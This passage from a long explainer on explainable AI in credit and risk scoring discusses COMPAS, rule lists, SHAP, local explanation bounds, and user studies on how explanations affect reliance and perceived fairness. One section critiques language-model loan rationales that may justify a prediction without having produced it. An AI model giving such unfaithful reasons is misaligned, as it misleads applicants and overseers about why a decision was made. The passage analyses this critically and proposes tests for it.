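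Their evidence supports only "not necessarily." They had no data on the questions about work, education and substance abuse, so they had to assume that the lower edge included people with the best possible answers. They acknowledge that outsiders cannot verify their hypotheses, and that some of the questions seem to measure economic position, such as one about how hard it is to find a job above the minimum wage. Their reconstruction therefore undermines the regression as proof that COMPAS uses race, but it doesn't show that the score is free of proxies for race, and it doesn't address the difference in error rates.

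The COMPAS dispute is better evidence against secrecy than against complexity. Rudin remarks that COMPAS would be interpretable if its owner published it, and publication would have shown which inputs it uses without the need for regressions. There was also a simple alternative, a rule list that the CORELS algorithm learned from the Broward County data. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS.

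### What post-hoc explanations can offer

Some black boxes have no readable substitute. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* argues that transparent models cannot adequately capture many real problems. It cites Watson and colleagues, who argue that doctors are obliged to use whatever technology gives patients the best outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. Even Rudin accepts that some applications may need a black box, though she had not come across such a case among high-stakes decisions. This defence of black boxes is weaker for credit, where the data are tables of meaningful features, than for genetic or image data.

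Fitted explanations can also help a model's builders find faults, which requires less precision than telling an applicant why she was refused. One of Rudin's own examples is a neural network for reading chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable", printed on images from a certain type of machine. She writes that an interpretable model, or even an explained black box, would have revealed the problem. An explanation that was wrong about some patients could still have done so.

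For models made of decision trees, including XGBoost, the Tree SHAP algorithm avoids sampling noise by calculating Shapley values exactly, and it does so in reasonable time. The lender still has to choose a baseline, and the values still divide the combined effects of features among those features by convention.

We can at least measure other errors, by comparing a linear fit's predictions with the model's outputs on inputs that we didn't use for the fit. The equal-weight explanation of Ana's refusal accounts for 70 per cent of the variation in the lender's decisions over the sixteen possible forms. An outsider could calculate this figure without seeing the points table, and a lender could print it beside the explanation. The figure measures only agreement with outputs, so a high one wouldn't rule out an explanation that names renting.

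Nagarajan and Li give conditions under which local fits also hold for new people. Their result concerns methods such as MAPLE, which fit each explanation to real cases weighted by how close they are to the person, whereas LIME uses newly generated copies. With a limited number of real cases, an explanation can match them by chance and fail on the next applicant.

They measure the error by taking a real person, choosing someone nearby, and checking how well the neighbour's explanation predicts the model's output for the first person. The more common measure tests a person's explanation on artificial neighbours, which makes it more sensitive to erratic outputs for unrealistic inputs. They then prove an upper limit on the average error for new people. This limit depends on the error for the cases already seen and on a quantity ρ measuring how little the neighbourhoods overlap. For m cases, ρ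 ranges from 1, when all the neighbourhoods are identical, to √m, when none overlap.

Narrow neighbourhoods make it easy to fit the known cases but leave few cases in each one, so the fit is less likely to hold for new cases. With 10,000 cases, ρ could be as high as 100, which would make the limit useless. In experiments with neural networks on standard datasets, the fit was still reasonably good at widths where ρ grew only like m to the power 0.2, which would be about 6 for 10,000 cases if the constant of proportionality is 1. The researchers warn that the limit becomes far too loose when there are many features, and because it concerns an average, it guarantees nothing about the explanation that any one applicant receives.

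### Building a readable model from the explanations

A lender that has already chosen a black box could try to train a transparent global model that agrees with the local explanations. In *Learning Global Transparent Models Consistent with Local Contrastive Explanations*, Pedapati, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020) do this with two altered versions of each person. In their example, a bank's model rejects a 27-year-old who earns 50,000 and owes 30,000. The model would still reject him if he owed 20,000, but would accept him if he earned 70,000.

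The transparent model is consistent for this person if it matches the black box's decisions for the real applicant, the version with less debt and the version with the higher salary. To encourage this, the method turns each person's two altered versions into a set of ranges, such as a salary between two limits. Each set of ranges becomes a new yes-or-no feature, and a small decision tree is trained on these features alone.

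The researchers tested the method on six datasets, with neural networks as the black boxes. For breast-cancer diagnosis, the tree was consistent for 50 per cent of cases, against 19 per cent for an ordinary tree trained on the original data. For 30,000 credit-card customers, the figures were only 7.0 and 3.5 per cent. The credit-card tree was right for 75 per cent of the altered versions that reverse the decision and 56 per cent of those that preserve it, but it rarely got everything right for the same person. It was also less accurate than the network, at 60 per cent against 69.

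Even the better tree therefore contradicted the network or its explanation for 93 per cent of the credit-card customers. A bank that kept the network and explained its decisions with the tree would give most of these customers an unreliable account. The bank could remove the contradiction by letting the tree make the decisions, but then it would have little reason to train a tree to imitate the network instead of training the best readable model it could.

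### Equally good models that give different reasons

Replacing a black box with a readable model makes it possible to state the true reasons, but it doesn't make those reasons unique. Suppose a second lender gives 7 points for high credit use, 4 for a short history, 4 for a delinquency and 1 for many inquiries, and refuses anyone with 8 or more. It makes the same decision as the first lender on all sixteen possible forms, so no test of their decisions could tell the two apart.

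Their explanations can still differ. Measured against the average of P1 to P7, Ana's contributions are as follows.

| | First lender | Second lender |
|---|---|---|
| High credit use | 1.29 | 3.00 |
| Short credit history | 1.43 | 2.86 |
| Many inquiries | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The first lender would name her credit history as the main reason and the second would name her credit use, even though both models are interpretable, both contributions are exact, and the baseline is the same group of people. Statements about decisions don't differ in this way. Ordinary credit use would have got her the loan from either lender, and the same rules are sufficient for refusal at both, because these facts depend only on which forms lead to refusal.

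Models that agree on the past record can also differ on new people. For example, the altered table that gives 4 points for a short history disagrees with the original about P8 but not about Ana or P1 to P7. In the altered table, history earns Ana more points than credit use. Before P8 applies, the past decisions favour neither table. Once P8 is approved, we can tell that high credit use must be worth more points than a short history, because P6 was refused with high credit use and many inquiries, while P8 was approved with a short history and many inquiries.

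Real lenders have far more data, but many models can still be almost equally accurate and disagree about individuals, as Rudin and Shaposhnik's models did on the FICO records. The reasons given to a refused applicant may therefore depend on which of these models the lender chose for convenience. The reasons are still faithful to the chosen model, and the lender should give them, but presenting them as facts about why such applicants default would go too far. A lender could check how much the choice matters by fitting a range of models with almost the same accuracy and counting how often an applicant's main reason changes.

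Even a readable model's explanations can need trimming, since a path through a decision tree may include conditions that made no difference to the decision. According to *No silver bullet*, irreducible reasons, which contain no unnecessary conditions, are quick to compute for both decision trees and rule lists.

### Reasons written by a language model

Language models can produce a prediction together with a paragraph of reasons. The paragraph reads more like a loan officer's explanation than a list of coefficients does, but a model can write fluent reasons for almost any prediction. In *TLRD*, Liang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried to tie such text to the data. Their tests included 50,000 loan applications from the large Home Credit dataset.

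A large "teacher" model first receives an applicant's record, statistics about the whole dataset, sixteen similar past cases and the true outcome. It writes an explanation of why that outcome is plausible, covering the applicant's features, how they compare with the statistics, and patterns among the similar cases. A smaller "student" model then learns to write this kind of explanation, followed by a prediction, from the applicant's record alone.

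The teacher already had the answer when it wrote its text, so the text justifies that answer rather than recording how a prediction was reached. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the text may contain plausible but unsupported arguments, and that the student can learn to repeat them.

They checked the students' output in several ways, using 100 cases from each of four datasets. In the check most directly related to the prediction, they removed the student's conclusion, gave the remaining reasons to another language model, GPT-5.5, and asked which prediction those reasons supported. GPT-5.5 chose the student's prediction in 97 to 100 per cent of cases, including all of the Home Credit cases.

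So the reasons nearly always support the prediction that follows, but this doesn't show that they produced it. Suppose a language model refused Ana because of her credit use but wrote that she rents and has a short history, both common among refused applicants. The text would still pass the check, because a reader would correctly guess that she was refused. The student writes its reasons before its prediction, so they could influence the result. To find out, researchers could replace the reasons with an argument for the opposite outcome and see whether the prediction changes to match, or change a feature presented as decisive and run the model again. Liang and colleagues report neither experiment.

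The reasons also don't show whether the prediction is right. On Home Credit, an 8-billion-parameter student model reached an F1 score of 26.3 per cent, up from 20.4 without the training, while XGBoost scored 29.8. F1 combines the share of predicted defaulters who do default with the share of all defaulters that the model finds. If those two shares were equal, about three-quarters of the people the student predicted to default would repay, and each of those wrong predictions would come with a well-argued paragraph supporting it.

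The factual details were more reliable. On Home Credit, the three students misquoted 2 of about 18,300 numbers, including the applicants' own values and the dataset statistics. According to the check, similar past cases also supported what the student had written about them in 98 to 99 per cent of the loan cases.

But the student doesn't look up past cases when it makes a prediction. It writes about "similar default records" from patterns it learned in training, so the lender has no consulted records to show an applicant who asks for them. A lender could retrieve real cases afterwards and compare them with the text, as the researchers did.

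Liang and colleagues observed Home Credit applicants with a similarity of 0.99 but different outcomes. They don't claim that every explanation identifies a decisive pattern, and they recommend the system only as support for a human decision.

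## How people use each kind of explanation

An explanation can be fully consistent with its model and still not help the reader. To test whether it helps, researchers give people a task, such as deciding on loan applications, and compare how they do with different explanations. The results depend on what the researchers measure, because an explanation that helps with one thing may not help with another. For example, reading an explanation of why Ana was refused a loan might make someone better at predicting what the model will do with the next applicant, but no better at noticing when the model is wrong, making good lending decisions or judging whether Ana's refusal was fair.

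Some kinds of explanation have also been studied far more than others. Of the healthcare studies in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025), 58 used feature importance, 14 examples, 10 rules and 8 counterfactuals.

### Predicting the model

The judges in the FICO challenge had to infer a model's prediction from its explanation. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) used a similar task to compare rules with weights, which give each feature a number, as a points table does. The explanations described the whole model rather than a single decision. Participants predicted the model's output with and without the explanation in front of them.

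For a model that classified mushrooms, people who could see the rules were right 78.7 per cent of the time, against 65.6 per cent for people who could see the weights. Once the explanations were taken away, people who had used rules did significantly worse than before, while people who had used weights did about as well. For a model of wine quality, people who had used weights did better than people who had used rules once the explanations were gone. Rules therefore seem easier to read than to remember. That matters little to an applicant, who can keep the letter. A loan officer who wants to anticipate the model all day might be better off with a points table, though results for mushrooms and wine may not apply to lending.

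*LEAFAGE* (2018) tested explanations of predicted house prices on the general public. Participants rated explanations that showed similar houses as significantly more transparent than feature importance or no explanation. On an objective measure of transparency, however, similar houses were not significantly better than no explanation, and feature importance was significantly worse than none. Anyone relying on the ratings alone would have overestimated how much the examples helped.

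### Catching the model's errors

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), Valerie Chen, Liao and colleagues (a different group from the Chen and colleagues in the FICO entry) asked 26 people either to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 or to guess a person's profession from an online biography. Each participant decided 16 cases alone, then again with the model's prediction and an explanation. The explanation was a set of LIME feature weights for half the cases, and for the other half it was the two most similar training cases, each with the model's prediction and the true answer. The model was wrong about 6 of the 16 cases.

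Adding up the counts they published for the two tasks gives these shares of correct decisions:

| | Model right | Model wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 70.4% | 44.2% | 60.6% |
| With feature weights | 87.7% | 20.5% | 62.5% |
| With similar cases | 87.7% | 43.6% | 71.2% |

When the model was right, people did equally well with feature weights or similar cases. When it was wrong, people shown feature weights accepted many errors that they had avoided on their own. Similar cases prevented this, but they didn't help people catch more errors than they had caught unaided.

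The similar cases were most useful when the model had been wrong about them. If the model was wrong about the current person and about both similar cases, participants made the right decision 20 times out of 23. If it was wrong about the current person but right about both similar cases, they did so only 9 times out of 33. The model was never wrong about both similar cases when it was right about the current person, so errors on both were never a false alarm, though a larger set of cases would probably have included some false alarms.

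Valerie Chen and colleagues point out that people with similar cases did better than either people or the model alone. This depends on the mix of cases, because the researchers deliberately included many errors. The model was right about 62.5 per cent of the cases in the experiment, but in ordinary tests it was right about 80.8 per cent of incomes and 75.4 per cent of professions. If we reweight the results to those rates, people with similar cases would be right about 81 per cent of the time on incomes and 76 per cent on professions, almost exactly the same as the model alone. (This assumes that people would treat the model the same way if it made fewer mistakes.)

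The sample was also small, the participants were unusually experienced with machine learning, and the researchers call their statistics exploratory. No participant saw the model's prediction without an explanation, so the gain in the cases the model got right could come from the prediction alone.

Other experiments have been less favourable to examples. Valerie Chen's group cites a study by Wang and Yin in which examples did worse than feature-based explanations at getting people to follow a model only when they should. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) describes a stock-trading experiment in which people followed a confident but wrong model more often with examples than with feature-based or rule-based explanations. Van der Waa and colleagues compared rules with examples in *Evaluating XAI* (2021) and found that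 both seemed to persuade people to follow even incorrect advice.

The studies used different tasks and kinds of examples, which may explain some of the disagreement. An example can warn the reader only if it shows a case the model got wrong and the reader looks at it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that participants often spent very little time on the explanations.

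### Making better decisions

Chae, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, compared three kinds of explanation on loan applications. They trained a random forest on the records of a Dutch financial institution, adding some features they generated themselves, such as income and credit score. Each of 179 participants saw four applications, two of which the model had predicted wrongly, and decided on each one before and after seeing an explanation. One group saw feature importance from LIME, another saw rules from Anchors, and a third saw counterfactuals from DiCE. The researchers told about half the participants that the model was 96 per cent accurate and the rest that it was 63 per cent accurate.

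The table combines these two halves. The first two result columns are out of four decisions, and confidence is rated from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Correct decisions, before → after | Agreed with the model, before → after | Confidence, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | 2.13 → 2.33 | 3.30 → 3.03 | 3.68 → 3.74 |
| Rules | 2.33 → 2.38 | 3.21 → 3.26 | 3.80 → 3.94 |
| Counterfactuals | 2.07 → 2.38 | 3.36 → 3.45 | 3.89 → 3.80 |

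The improvement with counterfactuals was 0.43 standard deviations and statistically significant (p = 0.002). The effects of feature importance (0.22) and rules (0.05) were not significant. Feature importance reduced how often people agreed with the model by 0.30 standard deviations (p = 0.025). Counterfactuals did not significantly change agreement (p = 0.50), although Chae and colleagues conclude that they increased it as well as improving performance. No explanation significantly changed confidence.

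The evidence for counterfactuals is weaker than the p-value suggests. The group that received them started with the fewest correct decisions and finished level with the group that received rules, so part of its improvement could be because it started low by chance. Nobody reconsidered the applications without an explanation, and a second look alone might have helped. The researchers also tested each kind of explanation separately instead of comparing the improvements. Judging from the published figures, counterfactuals improved performance by 0.11 decisions more than feature importance did (standard error about 0.15) and by 0.26 more than rules did (standard error about 0.16). Neither difference is clearly distinguishable from chance.

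All three groups also scored close to 2, what they would have scored by following the model on every application. They agreed with the model on more than three of the four applications, so they must have missed many of its errors.

People who believed the model was 96 per cent accurate made fewer correct decisions at the start than people who believed it was 63 per cent accurate. Chae and colleagues suggest that the first group trusted the model too readily. But the two groups agreed with the model about equally often before the explanations, so excess trust can't fully explain the difference.

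In a larger test, Cau and Spano asked 288 people to decide on eight loan requests with no AI, with the AI's prediction alone, or with one of four kinds of explanation: examples, features, rules or counterfactuals. Feature-based explanations did not make people more accurate than the other conditions did. When the AI was right, counterfactuals made people rely on it more and with less mental effort. Cau and Spano write in their abstract that counterfactuals improved overall accuracy, but in their introduction they say only that counterfactuals potentially did.

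In both loan experiments, people found counterfactuals harder to understand. Chae and colleagues' participants were most satisfied with rules and least satisfied with counterfactuals. A lender that surveyed its customers to choose explanations would therefore probably choose rules, but the same experiment gives little reason to think that rules improve decisions.

#### What the studies show together

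*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles on classification tasks. People did better with an AI and its explanations than with no help. But in the comparison with the AI's predictions alone, which covered 7,706 participants, adding explanations improved performance only slightly. The kind of explanation made no significant difference. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true effect may be even smaller.

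This makes the results for counterfactuals in lending less likely to hold generally, but it doesn't contradict them, because lending could be an exception. We also can't tell from it how rules compare, because Haag puts anchors in the same category as counterfactuals.

A model's confidence in its prediction may influence people more than any explanation. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment in which explanations of individual predictions did not significantly improve performance compared with showing the model's confidence. Cau and Spano reached a similar result in a confirmatory analysis of two studies, one on loan approval and one on job applications. Confidence was the strongest predictor in both. The invented lender could give a loan officer similar information by printing Ana's 6 points next to the cut-off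 of 4. This would show how far she was from approval, but not how likely she was to default.

Small changes in presentation may also matter. In a house-price experiment in *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), participants chose between their own estimate and the AI's. People who received counterfactuals stated as intervals chose the AI significantly more often than people with no explanation, while feature importance and counterfactuals with single values made no significant difference. When the researchers hid three of the ten features, the advantage of intervals disappeared. Relying on the AI more often is an improvement only if its estimates are better than the person's own.

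### Judging whether a decision was fair

A refused applicant does not get to make the decision, but she may want to know whether it was just. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, described invented people who had received bad news from an automated system, such as a refused loan or a higher insurance premium. Participants read one of four kinds of explanation and rated, among other things, whether the process was fair and whether the person deserved the outcome:

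- input influence, a list of features with the size and direction of their effects;
- sensitivity, how much each feature would have to differ to change the decision;
- case-based, the most similar past case;
- demographic, statistics about people of the same age, gender and so on.

In one study, 325 people each saw a single kind of explanation, or none, for a series of cases. The kind of explanation mostly made no significant difference. It had a barely significant effect on how fair people thought the loan process was (p = 0.046), accounting for about 3 per cent of the variation in those ratings, judging by the published statistics.

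In the other study, 65 people compared all four kinds of explanation for the same person. This time, the kind of explanation clearly affected how fair people thought the loan process was (p < 0.001), and it accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation. People consistently rated case-based explanations lower than sensitivity-based ones, and sometimes lower than the other kinds. An applicant who receives only similar cases might therefore not find them unfair, but she might if another lender had told her what she needed to change.

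Interviews with 19 other people suggest why. Some objected to judging a person by what somebody else had done. In one of the insurance examples, the company explains Sarah's premium by describing Claire, a similar customer who later had an accident, even though Sarah had no control over Claire's driving. Participants were more accepting when an explanation showed a realistic way to get a different result, as sensitivity-based explanations can.

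However, Claire's case shows what happened to her afterwards, not how the company treated her. The invented lender could instead tell Ana that it refused P6, who has fewer risk points than she does. That explanation appeals to equal treatment, which people may find fairer than a prediction based on a stranger's behaviour. Binns and colleagues did not test that kind of explanation. They invented all the explanations they did test, and the participants had nothing at stake.

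A useful explanation can receive a low fairness rating because it exposes bias in the model. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, reports an experiment in which sensitivity-based and case-based explanations received the lowest fairness ratings when they exposed a model's bias. A lender that chose the explanation with the highest fairness ratings could therefore choose the one that best hid the bias.

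Neither of the loan experiments from 2025 measured perceived fairness, so they neither confirm nor overturn these results.

### Applicants, loan officers and auditors

Few participants were people who would use these explanations in practice. In the fairness studies, they judged decisions about someone else. They preferred explanations that show how to get a better outcome, and real applicants probably do too, perhaps more strongly. But someone who has just been denied a loan may react differently from someone reading about a fictional driver.

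The participants in Chae and colleagues' study acted as loan officers, but they were students, researchers and people recruited online, and most had never worked with explainable AI. Chae and colleagues recommend repeating the test with domain experts. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments in which domain experts could delegate prediction tasks to an AI. Explanations of the AI's overall logic helped the experts judge their own ability, and they then delegated more often and more effectively. This gives some support to explaining the whole model to loan officers, not only single decisions, although the experiments did not compare the two kinds of explanation.

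The most relevant result for auditors is that some kinds of explanation made a model's bias easier to see. Unlike the participants in these experiments, an auditor with access to the model and many past decisions can also check an explanation directly.

### Whether contradictions reduce trust

None of these experiments tests global consistency, so Rudin and Shaposhnik's claim that contradictions reduce trust remains an argument and not a measurement.

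Valerie Chen and colleagues come closest to studying explanations that contradict the model's own decisions. Some of their participants saw similar cases that the model had got wrong, and often overrode the model as a result. In those cases, though, the model's predictions contradicted what was true.

*Don't Be Fooled* (2025), an experiment with 160 people, shows that incorrect explanations can do harm even when the advice is correct. Participants given this combination inferred flawed strategies from the explanations and afterwards had a poorer grasp of how to do the task. This is a reason to care whether explanations are true, but an explanation such as "rents, refuse" can mislead people without contradicting any past case.

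To isolate the effect of consistency, researchers could give everyone the same explanation of Ana's refusal, "high credit use, refuse", and vary only the past case shown with it. One group would see P6, who had high credit use and was refused, and the other would see P3, who had high credit use but got the loan. If the second group trusted the lender less, the contradiction would be the likely cause. P3 also has fewer risk points than P6, though, so the researchers would need to test other pairs of cases to rule out that difference.

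The size of any effect would also depend on whether people notice the contradiction. An applicant usually sees only her own notice, so she may never learn about P3. A loan officer who reads hundreds of explanations is more likely to see it. The experiment should therefore include a version in which participants have to find P3 among other past cases, because showing him to them directly would measure how they react to a contradiction but not how often they would discover one.
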